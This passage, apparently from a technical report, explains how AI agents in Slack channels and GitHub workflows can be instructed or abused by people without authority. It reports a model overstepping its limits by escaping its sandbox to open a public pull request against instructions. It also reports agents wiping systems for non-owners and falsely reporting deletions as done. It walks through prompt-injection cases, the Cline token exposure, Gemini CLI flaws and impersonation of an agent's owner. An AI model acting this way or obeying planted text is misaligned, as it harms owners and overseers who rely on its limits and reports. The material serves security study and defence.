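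Dan's software should repeat the check for every message. Someone can reopen an archived code channel months later, when some members may have changed jobs and lost access to the code.

Makers also need to decide who can approve an agent's actions. Slack's *Governance and trust* advises them to require approval before an agent creates, sends or deletes anything, but it doesn't specify which channel members may give it.

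### The diff in the channel

Checking who can direct an agent does not limit who can read its results. Copilot would refuse to change the invoicing code for Chloe, but in a public code channel she can read whatever it posts while working for Ana.

Often that includes the code. An agent can post a diff, a file that shows the lines it added or removed, usually with some of the lines around them. Slack saves the file in the channel, where every member can open it, and makes it searchable. Chloe can't open the repository on GitHub, but she can read part of it in Slack, even after the agent archives the channel.

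Once the agent copies the code into Slack, GitHub's permissions no longer protect the copy. If Chloe later asks another agent how the company dates its invoices, that agent can search Slack with her access, find the diff and quote it to her.

### Searching with Ana's access

Agents search Slack through its Real-time Search API, which lets an app search messages and files without keeping a copy of them. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, the app searches on behalf of a particular user and receives only content that user can access.

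An app can search public channels with its own bot token if it includes an "action token", a code that Slack sends with the message that prompted the search. To search private channels or direct messages, the app needs a user token. An administrator must approve this access, and Ana must consent to it for her own conversations. A search made on Ben's behalf cannot return messages from a private channel that only Ana belongs to, so the API prevents the agent from using her access for his request.

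But the API returns its results to the agent rather than directly to Ana. The agent writes an answer and posts it with a separate call, using the "chat:write" permission. That permission lets the app post in channels and conversations, and Slack doesn't restrict where the text can come from. If the agent searches with Ana's access and posts the answer in the billing channel, Chloe can read it there.

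In one of Slack's sample workflows, an app searches the user's public channels, private channels and direct messages for a discussion about reporting, then posts quarterly revenue figures in a channel at the user's request. The workflow has no step for checking who can read that channel.

### How the channel narrows the search

Slack does limit some searches according to where they take place. Let P be the public channels in the workspace and c the channel where someone calls the agent. The search covers

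- P, if c is public
- {c} ∪ P, if c is private or a group message
- {c}, if c is a channel shared with another company

Full members of the channel can already read all of this in Slack, so an answer based on such a search contains nothing they couldn't find themselves. The rule is slightly stricter than necessary. If everyone in the billing channel also belongs to a private finance channel, the agent could safely quote it, but the search leaves it out.

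The protection works only if Slack can identify where a search comes from. According to Slack's *assistant.search.context method*, the technical reference for these searches, a call with a user token doesn't need an action token, and the field that identifies the channel is optional. Slack doesn't explain how it would apply the limit to a call that includes neither. An agent could apparently use such a call to search all of Ana's private conversations and post what it found in a public channel.

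Slack forbids agent makers from exposing messages or files to anyone who couldn't access them in Slack, and under its design guide, agents should be "audience-aware" in channels. These are instructions to developers, and Slack's documentation describes no automatic check on an agent's replies. A company that installs an agent therefore has to rely on the agent's maker to follow the instructions.

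The limit also applies only to Slack's own content. If the agent gets the invoicing code from GitHub or a salary table from a shared drive, Slack has no record of who is allowed to read the original.

### The Slack AI dispute of 2024

Slack faced a related problem with its own assistant two years before code channels. Slack AI answered members' questions using the public channels in their workspace and the private conversations they belonged to. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor reported that someone with an account in the workspace could influence Slack AI's answers to other people by posting instructions in a public channel. If a colleague then asked about something private and followed a link in the answer, private information could reach whoever had posted the instructions.

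PromptArmor told Slack about the problem on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence of a vulnerability was insufficient, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Every member of a workspace can search its public channels, including ones they have not joined, and Slack called this "intended behavior".

That reply was correct about visibility, because Slack AI had searched only what the person asking could read. But PromptArmor's complaint was that the right to post in a public channel gave one member a way to instruct an assistant that was working for someone else and could read that person's private conversations. Checking the requester's access could not prevent this, because the requester was entitled to read both the private messages and the one planted in the public channel.

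PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack's statement the next day (Slack, 2024) said the problem arose "under very limited and specific circumstances" and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain how the patch worked. Slack never told SC Media directly that it had fixed the problem PromptArmor described, although the dates and descriptions match.

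In 2025 Slack restricted how much data apps from outside its app directory could retrieve. Rob Seaman, then its chief product officer, explained in TechTarget's *Salesforce rewires Slack for agentic AI, enterprise search* that the membership of private channels and group messages changes, and Slack wanted access to the data to change with it. If an outside company copied a private channel in March, someone who left the channel in April might still be able to search the copy through that company's app. The Real-time Search API addresses this by searching current content, and apps are not allowed to store the results. A model could still follow instructions planted in a message, a risk Slack's design guide warns developers about.

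### Private answers

An agent can avoid showing Ana's answer to Chloe by sending it only to Ana. Slack tells makers to share private information only in direct messages, private channels or ephemeral messages, which appear in a channel but are visible to only one person. A private channel is suitable only if everyone in it is allowed to see the information. Slackbot, Slack's own assistant, keeps its conversations private to each user, according to Salesforce's *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter*.

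Glean's *Configure bot responses in channels* describes a private mode for using the company's workplace search assistant in shared channels. The assistant posts a notice that an answer is available. Ana opens the notice and has the assistant write an answer from the documents she is allowed to read. She can then post it in the thread. If she neither posts nor deletes it, her colleagues can request their own answers, based on what they are allowed to read.

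Even so, before Ana posts her answer, she has to judge whether the others may read it. The list of sources can also reveal private information, because Glean may show people the title of a private document and a link to it even if they can't open it. Chloe would learn a lot from a title such as "Plan to close the Leeds office".

Private answers also defeat much of the purpose of a code channel. If Ben never sees the answer the agent gave Ana, he can't point out mistakes in it. The agent may also write several versions of the same answer, and colleagues may then disagree without realising they have read different ones.

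### Shared answers that everyone may read

The agent could instead post one answer in the channel and use only material that every member may see. For Slack messages, the limits on search already come close to this. For other sources, the agent's maker has to check the members' access to each document. In a channel of 40 people, an answer based on 20 documents could require

40 × 20 = 800 checks

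In a public channel, all 600 members of the workspace can read the answer, so the same method would take 12,000 checks. The agent's maker can save work by checking groups instead of individuals, if the company's groups match its permissions.

The answers will also be less useful, because one member without access to the code keeps every diff out of the channel. PromptQL recommends testing an agent by asking it the same question three times, as a user with broad access, a user with little access and an unknown user. If the answer will be shared, an administrator should also read it as the person with the least access would, whoever asked the question.

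### A separate code channel

Ana can open a private code channel and admit only people who may read the repository. The agent can then post diffs that all of them can see and discuss. This is the most practical remedy for coding because most code channels last no more than a day, so somebody has to watch the membership only for that long.

If the request comes from a public channel, the code channel will also be public unless Ana makes it private. She must also make sure that nobody adds Chloe partway through. Workato leaves a similar decision to the builder of an agent, who has to select each channel where it may respond. Its guide, *Channel support*, warns that everyone in a channel may be able to see what the agent retrieves.

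The separate channel excludes Chloe, who reported that the dates were wrong and may know best whether the fix is right. Ana can relay her questions, or the agent can post a preview of a corrected invoice, without the code, in the billing channel. The closing summary in the original thread should also leave out the code.

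## Agents on public GitHub repositories: when anyone can write to them

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public GitHub repository, whereas only people in the company can write to the agent in a Slack code channel. Many projects now have an agent read every new issue, and the agent may hold credentials that the project would never give a stranger.

Suppose Ana's company publishes part of its invoicing code as a free library in a public repository. Strangers report bugs there, so Ana sets up a triage agent to label new issues and look for duplicates. Erik, who has no connection with the company, opens an issue. He can't change the company's code, but the agent that reads his issue might be able to.

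### From Erik's issue to the project's token

GitHub Actions is the service that runs a repository's automated jobs. A file called a workflow specifies which events start a job and what the job does. From Erik's issue to the agent's output, the path is:

1. Erik opens an issue. The workflow lists new issues as a trigger, so GitHub starts a job.
2. The job runs under an identity that belongs to GitHub Actions, not to Erik. Its token has the same permissions whoever triggered the job, according to an answer in the forum thread *Who can manually trigger a workflow using workflow_dispatch*.
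3. The workflow file sets the token's scopes. In Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a sample workflow for answering comments lets the job write to code, issues and pull requests. It also gives the job a secret, the key for using Claude.
4. The agent reads Erik's text and acts with the job's tools and credentials.
5. The agent's output becomes a comment, a label or a code change, or goes to a later step that may have broader permissions.

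Erik's own permissions stop mattering at the second step, and from there the agent can become a confused deputy.

GitHub places tighter limits on strangers' code than on their text. cynarski.dev's *Triggers and Privilege*, a guide to securing workflows, compares what a job can receive after different events. In the table below, a fork is a copy of the repository that a stranger can edit and submit back.

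| Event | Who can cause it | Token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code pushed to the repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Yes |
| Pull request from a fork, usual trigger | Anyone | Read-only | No |
| Pull request from a fork, "pull_request_target" trigger | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |

A workflow can request fewer permissions than this. Treating code and text differently made more sense when simple scripts handled issues, because a script that adds a label usually does the same thing whatever the issue contains, while a model's actions may depend on the issue's text.

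The rule for forks withholds secrets, including the key the job needs to use the model, so Anthropic's sample review workflow skips pull requests from forks of public repositories. A maintainer (someone who runs the project) may then be tempted to use the trigger that supplies secrets.

### Cline's release token

Cline is an open-source programming agent. In December 2025, the company behind it added a workflow in which Claude read new issues. The company let any GitHub user start the workflow and let Claude run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

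The job's token could read the code and write to issues but could not push changes. However, the job shared stored files with the workflow that published nightly releases, and that workflow had the credentials for publishing Cline. Someone who took control of the triage agent could use the shared files to reach those credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the triage workflows within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry people use to install JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active.

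On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the computers of people who had not asked for it. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. Rizwan reports that the unauthorised version contained no malicious code and that nobody had tampered with the source code or the editor extensions. He traces the token's exposure to the triage workflow but does not explain how the person who used it obtained it.

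Cline has since stopped using AI triage, and any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. Its release workflows no longer use the shared storage. It also no longer uses long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a signed statement identifying the commit and workflow run that produced it.

Cline's mistake was to judge the agent's power by its token. Through an agent like this, a stranger may be able to reach

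{what the job's token allows} ∪ {secrets in the job} ∪ {what other jobs do with its files}

Cline had kept the first set small, but the last exposed the release credentials. Rizwan calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", that is, the ability to run commands.

### Gemini CLI's defaults

Google's Gemini CLI is an agent that can run from a command line or in a GitHub workflow. In April 2026, Google disclosed two flaws in it, which the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates 10 out of 10 for severity.

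One flaw affected workflows that review pull requests. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded the settings there. If a stranger opened the pull request, that folder contained what the stranger had written, so Erik could have supplied settings that only the project's maintainers should control.

The other problem affected workflows that triage issues. Maintainers could list the commands the agent was allowed to run, but in a mode that skips confirmation, the software ignored the details of the list, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted any command.

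In both cases, an outsider could have run code inside the project's job, where the project's credentials are. The advisory does not report that anyone did. Since version 0.39.1, a maintainer has to mark a folder as trusted before Gemini CLI loads its settings, and the software enforces the list of commands even when it skips confirmation. Google tells maintainers whose workflows handle strangers' text to secure those workflows before marking the folder as trusted, but the setting is not evidence that they have done so.

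Anthropic and OpenAI were affected as well as Google. The security company Novee found related flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a workflow for OpenAI's Codex, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The vendors issued fixes, but Novee warned that more than 100 public repositories had similar configurations. Attackers had exploited some variants of the flaws in Anthropic's GitHub software before they became public, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*.

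### How often people try this

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually for triage. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied the workflow.

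The attackers tried to steal credentials in 19 cases and to get the agent to do some other job for them in 16. In the remaining eight, they tried to dictate the agent's verdict, for example that an issue had passed triage.

The true number of attempted attacks is probably higher, because the search excluded instructions in plain sight. Not every attempt succeeds, though. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after software removed the hidden text.

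Hidden text also makes human review less reliable. Ana could read Erik's issue, see only an ordinary bug report, and pass it to an agent that also receives a hidden paragraph.

Most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found had a legitimate purpose. In 178 projects, hidden notes helped coordinate the project's own agents, for instance by showing that one of them had claimed a task. But 47 of these notes, in ten projects, recorded that work had been approved, that a check had been skipped or that work was ready to merge. Anyone who can comment could type the same note. If the software that reads it doesn't check who posted it, Erik could approve his own request. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not test whether the software checks the author.

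### Who may start the agent

Projects can stop strangers from starting the agent. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in Actions, only people with write, maintainer or administrator permissions can start a workflow unless its author changes the setting, according to GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices*. Anthropic's software for GitHub also requires write access on issues and pull requests, and rejects bots that the maintainers have not listed. Cline had turned off the write-access check so that Claude could respond to strangers' issues.

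With the check in place, the agent doesn't act on Erik's issue until someone like Ana asks it to. But, as with Copilot in Slack, the check covers only the person who starts the run. If Ana types "@claude fix this" under Erik's issue, the agent reads text written by a stranger while it holds the project's credentials.

Bots can also hide who made a request. According to Libre-Chip's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a copy of GitHub's reference guide, a project can list bots that may start a workflow regardless of their role. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game project whose bot turns requests made on the chat service Discord into GitHub issues for a coding agent. One user asked for a new command that would also secretly award him a million points. A check on the issue's author would have examined the bot's account, not the user's.

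The permission check also has to cover the right moment. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a flaw in version 1.0.185 of Anthropic's software. That version checked a person's write access against one event but used a different event to decide which comments were too recent to include. Someone with GitHub's Triage role, which is below Write, could therefore get text into a run that had already passed the permission check.

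GitHub also offers a filter on the text itself. In GitHub's *Example* of automated maintenance, an agent can read only content with "approved" status. A trusted project member can give Erik's issue that status with an emoji reaction, or remove it with a disapproving one. Software outside the model enforces the rule, so the reaction has a definite effect, unlike an informal thumbs-up in Slack. Approval lets the agent read Erik's issue but doesn't give Erik the right to instruct the agent. Ana can vouch only for text she can see, so the project should remove hidden text before she approves an issue.

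### Read-only access

GitHub gives agents in Agentic Workflows read-only permissions by default and keeps secrets out of the agent's part of the job. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary Actions job shares the same trust domain, so an agent that follows a planted instruction could find the credentials of other tools.

An agent that cannot change anything can still reveal what it reads. Levi reports in *GitLost* that researchers at Noma Security used an issue in a public repository to get a GitHub agent to disclose material from the same organisation's private repositories. The person who opened the issue needed no access to the private repositories.

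Anyone can read a reply in a public repository, so the agent should not post anything from private repositories there. The standard workflow token covers only the repository that contains the workflow, so the agent can reach private repositories only if someone gives it another credential. Ana can protect those repositories by keeping that credential out of any job that reads strangers' text.

### A separate step for writing

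A triage agent still has to add labels or post comments. In Agentic Workflows, it does this through "safe outputs". Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which was still a working draft in October, the agent requests changes and a separate process with the necessary permissions makes them.

Before that happens, software checks the proposal. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and can limit their number, for example to three pull requests per run. The software also removes secrets and unwanted content such as links. Another job scans the proposed changes for threats, according to *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows*.

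These checks are better at stopping forbidden types of change than bad changes of a permitted type. If Ana allows the agent to label issues as "approved", Erik can try to persuade it to label his issue. If he succeeds, the checks will pass because the label and the issue are both permitted. If the label starts another workflow, that workflow will run without approval from anyone authorised to give it. Ana could avoid this by letting the agent add only labels that don't start workflows, such as "bug" or "duplicate".

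The process that receives the agent's output also has to treat it as untrusted. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes workflows in which a later step used a model's answer as part of a command. A stranger could influence that step through the agent, even if the agent had no dangerous tools. One example came from GitHub's official collection of workflow templates, which other projects can copy.

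### OpenAI's unauthorised pull request

In the Cline and Gemini cases, the danger came from outsiders who could write to a project's agent. OpenAI had the opposite problem when one of its models published work in someone else's repository.

OpenAI had an internal model that could work alone for long periods. It tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the model was told to post its results only to Slack. But the contest's instructions are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which should have blocked outside access, then opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

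OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it. One was by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the pull request while another company was testing the model on the same contest.

The contest invites submissions from the public, so GitHub had no reason to refuse the pull request. But being able to post on GitHub did not give the model permission to do so, and the people entitled to direct it had told it to use only Slack. The organisers' instructions were only information about how to submit a result, because the organisers could not decide on OpenAI's behalf to make the result public. OpenAI does not report whose GitHub account the model used.

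After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. The company built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the whole session, not just single actions. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

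OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It has restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. It gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the monitor helped. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi reads the post as a sign that OpenAI has accepted that its models will try to get around their sandboxes.

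A pull request on a public repository is visible as soon as it opens, so the monitor could have prevented the disclosure only by stopping the model during the hour it spent looking for a way out.

An agent can also publish private material without escaping from anything. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. If Ana's agent works on both the private invoicing code and the public library, a screenshot that would help reviewers in the private repository could show customers' invoices to everyone when posted in the public one.

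## The "Agents of Chaos" experiment: can an agent tell who may instruct it?

GitHub's software checks a person's write access before Copilot changes any code for them. In a February 2026 experiment described in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, files and a command line, then invited other researchers to try to break them. No software checked who was allowed to instruct the agents, so the models had to judge this for themselves.

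### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source program that the unauthorised Cline release installed. OpenClaw connects a model to chat services, tools and a stored memory. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service divided into servers and channels. The agents could run any command, some with full administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instruction files.

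Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and worked on a separate Discord server. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. The paper presents eleven case studies of what they found, then five in which an attack did not go as planned.

OpenClaw's security advice warns against this kind of use, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version of the paper that OpenClaw is not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not be able to message an agent directly. They had also given the agents more freedom to run commands than OpenClaw does by default. Still, a company could easily build something similar, as Dan did when he put an agent in a code channel with no check on who was writing to it.

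### How an agent was meant to know its owner

Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Chris owned Ash, and Andy owned Doug and Mira. When an owner first started an agent, OpenClaw asked for basic information about the user and saved the answers in text files. It added these files to the model's context at every turn, so the information about the owner appeared in the same stream of text as everyone's messages.

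The files could name the owner, but the model had no way to verify that a message came from that person. Shapira and colleagues found that agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive.

The agents were supposed to answer routine emails and talk to other researchers, so refusing everyone except the owner would not have worked either. They had to decide which requests a non-owner could reasonably make, without having been given a precise list.

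### Requests from non-owners

A researcher who did not own the agents Doug and Mira asked them to list directories, create and transfer files, and use internet services. They did most of what she asked without Andy's involvement. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. He could reasonably ask about an email he had sent to Ash, but Ash wrongly treated his ability to ask as permission to read other people's correspondence.

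The agent Jarvis managed a fictional owner's mailbox, which contained a US social security number, bank details and medical information. It refused to give a non-owner the social security number but then handed over the whole email that contained it. Jarvis never established whether this person was allowed to read the mailbox. A permission check on the mailbox would have blocked both requests.

In another case, a non-owner wanted Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it offered to reset its whole email setup and asked her to confirm. She did, and Ash wiped the setup, which Chris then had to reinstall. Asking for confirmation was sensible, but Ash asked someone who had no authority over Chris's system.

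Ash also published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, and he had a right to ask Ash to remove his name. But Ash also deleted information about the others from its memory and agreed to leave the server, though the researcher's complaint gave him no authority over either action. Chris ended the episode by telling Ash that it could stay.

Shapira and colleagues report that the agents also did not reliably keep track of who could read which channel. For example, Ash said it would reply only by email, but it posted the reply in a public Discord channel, revealing that the secret existed.

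### The wrong Chris

Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps the same user ID. A researcher whose requests Ash had already refused changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected the unchanged user ID and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash had no access to the earlier conversation in this channel and accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

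The user ID apparently helped in the first channel because the conversation already linked it to someone Ash had refused. Ash could recognise the same person without knowing the real Chris's ID. In the new channel, it had no earlier message to compare with and relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation. The two possible tests are:

- by name: accept if the display name is "Chris"
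- by account: accept if the user ID is the one that belongs to Chris

The researcher could pass the first test by changing a setting but could not pass the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so it is available in every channel.

That would help, but the model would still have to make the comparison, which ordinary software can do before the message reaches the model. If Ben changed his Slack name to "Ana", the check described earlier for Dan's agent would still look up Ben's account and find that he has only read access.

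Even a user ID doesn't reveal that someone has stolen the account, and it works on only one platform. So an agent that receives instructions by both Discord and email needs a reliable link between a person's accounts on each.

The weakness was still there nine days later, according to the dates on the published logs. A researcher posed as Chris again and had Ash send a made-up accusation against a named person to everyone on its mailing list.

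### Rules that someone else could edit

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The document was on a GitHub page that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher later added new rules, and Ash followed them, removing people from the server and sending emails meant to get Flux to shut down.

Ash mistakenly took standing instructions from a document without considering who could change it. Chris had not authorised the researcher to write rules for his agent. Ash made the problem worse by saving the link in memory, because the researcher could later change Ash's instructions without sending another message.

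The first version of the paper simply reported that Ash complied. In the revised version, Shapira and colleagues add that Ash refused about half the time. The researcher kept rewriting the rules, sometimes using what Ash had said in its refusals, until it complied in every case. A model that refuses half the time gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an even chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five would work would be

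1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The attempts were not independent, and learning from the refusals probably improved the researcher's chances.

### What the agents refused

The agents also refused many requests. One would not pass on a malicious message to other agents, even when the request included text made to look like a system command. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had disclosed its owner's emails, refused to alter them by editing the files on the mail server.

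Most of these requests would have been suspicious whoever made them. The agents' responses show that they could recognise some kinds of harm, but are weak evidence that they could tell an owner from anyone else. In one case, Doug refused to move a file for a researcher, but Mira moved it. Doug later warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira decided to stop carrying out her file requests.

In one test of identity, a researcher posing as Andy emailed Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging Andy's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true.

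A refusal also doesn't remove the agent's ability to do harm. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Jarvis correctly refused to edit the emails. But it shared storage with the mail server and, as the researcher had pointed out, could reach the files, so a different request might have succeeded.

### False reports of success

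Ash reset its email and reported that it had deleted the secret. But it had wiped only its local setup, and Chris then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The non-owner didn't get the deletion she wanted, and Chris lost a working email setup.

Ash also told the researcher who had complained about his name that the record of him was gone. It had removed his details from its files, but they were still in the conversation it was using. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but still replied whenever somebody new wrote to it.

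In another test, a non-owner asked Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. This time the monitoring existed, but Ash did not mention that the programs would keep using Chris's server until somebody stopped them.

An owner who relies on such reports may not realise that anything needs fixing. To check them, the owner needs a record from the system where the action took place, such as the email provider's record of whether the message still exists.

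### No failure rates

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether these failures could happen in a realistic setting, and one clear example is enough to show that they can. They did not try to estimate how often the failures happen or document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, but nobody can calculate a success rate without the total number of attempts.

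Readers also can't use the experiment to rank the two models. Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, appears in many of the worst cases, but it had a different owner from Doug and Mira, and the researchers did not give every agent the same tests.

The first version of the paper reported that a conversation loop between Ash and Flux had continued for at least nine days. In the revised version, Shapira and colleagues say it lasted about an hour, after which the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The researchers have published the conversation logs, so other people can check the accounts.

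The results don't apply directly to products that check permissions outside the model. For example, changing a display name in Slack would not give anyone write access through Copilot, and Claude Tag's channel access doesn't depend on who the model identifies as the owner.

### Measuring whose instructions count

Yang and colleagues gave 26 models the same tasks to measure how well they choose between users, and also had them guard protected records. Each simulated user had an authority level from 1 to 10. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The model receives all the requests at once, labelled by user, and lists which it accepts and which it refuses. When requests conflict, it should follow the person with more authority but also consider the company's overall interests.

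They scored each model's choices by comparing A, the set of instructions it accepted, with V, the set it should have accepted:

F1 = 2 × |A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

Suppose Ana makes two valid requests and Ben makes one that the agent should refuse. An agent that accepts all three scores

2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8

or 80 out of 100, even though it obeyed everyone. A score that sounds respectable can therefore include a serious authority error.

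Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 despite being the only model with a perfect privacy score, so a model can apparently be good at withholding information without being good at choosing whose instructions to follow. Some low scores may reflect formatting mistakes, because answers in the wrong format received no credit.

Models also carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 86% to 62%.

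This test was easier than the one Ash faced. The models received each user's name and authority level, so the scores measure how well a model applies a rule about authority when it already knows who has it. The rule was also simpler than most companies' permissions, since a chief executive usually outranks an engineer but may have no right to change the code. Yang and colleagues warn against using seniority as the rule in real systems and say authority should come from explicit policies on matters such as ownership and delegation.

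### The same rules in a prompt and in software

If a model doesn't apply a rule reliably, software can enforce it instead. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, compared the two approaches using the tasks that Yang and colleagues had developed. In the standard version, one model handled everyone's messages and had to protect the restricted information itself. Fan and colleagues' own system added software around the model:

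1. Before the model runs, the software looks up which protected items each user may see.
2. It makes a separate plan for each user, such as answering the request or refusing and offering an alternative.
3. A separate run of the model writes each user's reply, without the other users' conversations.
4. The software searches the reply for protected items that the user may not see. If it finds one, it replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

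As with GitHub's write-access check, nothing a user writes can change the result of the first step.

They tested one model from each of four families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and GPT). There were 18 scenarios, three ways of labelling the speakers and four settings, three of which had users trying to get around the rules:

18 × 3 × 4 = 216 configurations

The scores again measure privacy (the share of unauthorised users who received nothing protected) and utility (the share of authorised users who got their answer). In conversations of up to ten turns, the DeepSeek model alone scored 92.6% for privacy and 59.7% for utility, so about one in 14 unauthorised users received something protected and about two in five authorised users did not get their answer. With the added software, the scores rose to 100% for privacy and 98.9% for utility.

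All four models reached 100% for privacy with the software. To isolate the effect of the last step, Fan and colleagues also scored the replies before the final search:

| Model family | Privacy before the final search | Privacy after it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93.2% | 100% |
| Qwen | 99.8% | 100% |
| Gemini | 93.9% | 100% |
| GPT | 98.9% | 100% |

For DeepSeek, the separate plans and conversations appear to have done little for privacy, since 93.2% is close to the score of the model alone. The final search stopped the remaining leaks without blocking any answer an authorised user should have received. The higher utility came from the earlier steps.

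The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the final search removes almost exactly what the score counts as a leak. Fan and colleagues counted a reply as a leak if it contained an exact protected string, ignoring capital letters, and the final search looks for the same strings. If a salary of 89,500 were on the protected list, a reply that described it as "just under ninety thousand" could pass both the search and the scoring.

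The experiment also assumes that the software has the right identity for each user and a correct list of permissions, so it doesn't test for the mistake Ash made with the false Chris.

The added software was better at stopping forbidden answers than at making the model give good ones. With it, the GPT model gave authorised users what they were entitled to only 58.9% of the time, up from 25.7%. When users' instructions conflicted, the share of the most senior users' requirements that the model met rose from 30.9% to 78.1%, still leaving about a fifth unmet.

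Searching the reply also enforces permissions late. The leaks before the final search suggest that a model sometimes received protected text while writing to someone who wasn't allowed to see it. If the software never gives the model that text, the model can't repeat or paraphrase it. In Jarvis's case, the software would have had to refuse to open the mailbox for anyone but its owner.

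## What today's logs record: tracing one pull request back to the person who asked

Suppose Ana has an agent in the billing channel fix the invoice dates, the agent follows Chloe's suggestion to use the customer's time zone, and colleagues approve and merge its pull request. Three weeks later the accountants notice that invoices no longer carry the date at head office, and they want to know why. An auditor starts from the pull request and tries to answer six questions:

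- Who asked for the work?
- Which agent did it?
- Whose credentials did the agent use?
- Which messages shaped the result?
- Who approved it?
- What changed?

The auditor can most easily establish what changed, because GitHub keeps every line that a pull request adds or removes, whichever agent opened it. The pull request also shows who approved the merge. The other answers depend on the product, and the auditor may need records from three companies to get them.

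### Copilot in GitHub's audit log

If the agent was Copilot, the auditor can begin with GitHub's audit log, the service's own record of who did what and when. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the owner of an enterprise account can filter the log for Copilot and see its activity over the last 180 days. The main fields in the entry for the pull request might look like this:

```
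{
  "action": "pull_request.create",
  "actor_is_agent": true,
  "agent_session_id": "7f3c-example",
  "user": "ana"
}
```

"actor_is_agent" is always true in these entries. If a session produced the event, "agent_session_id" identifies it; otherwise, the field is absent. "user" is the person who initiated the event. The entry therefore identifies both the person and the agent, as a delegation token does. But it can identify only one person, and GitHub does not explain who that is if Ana starts a session and Dan later steers it.

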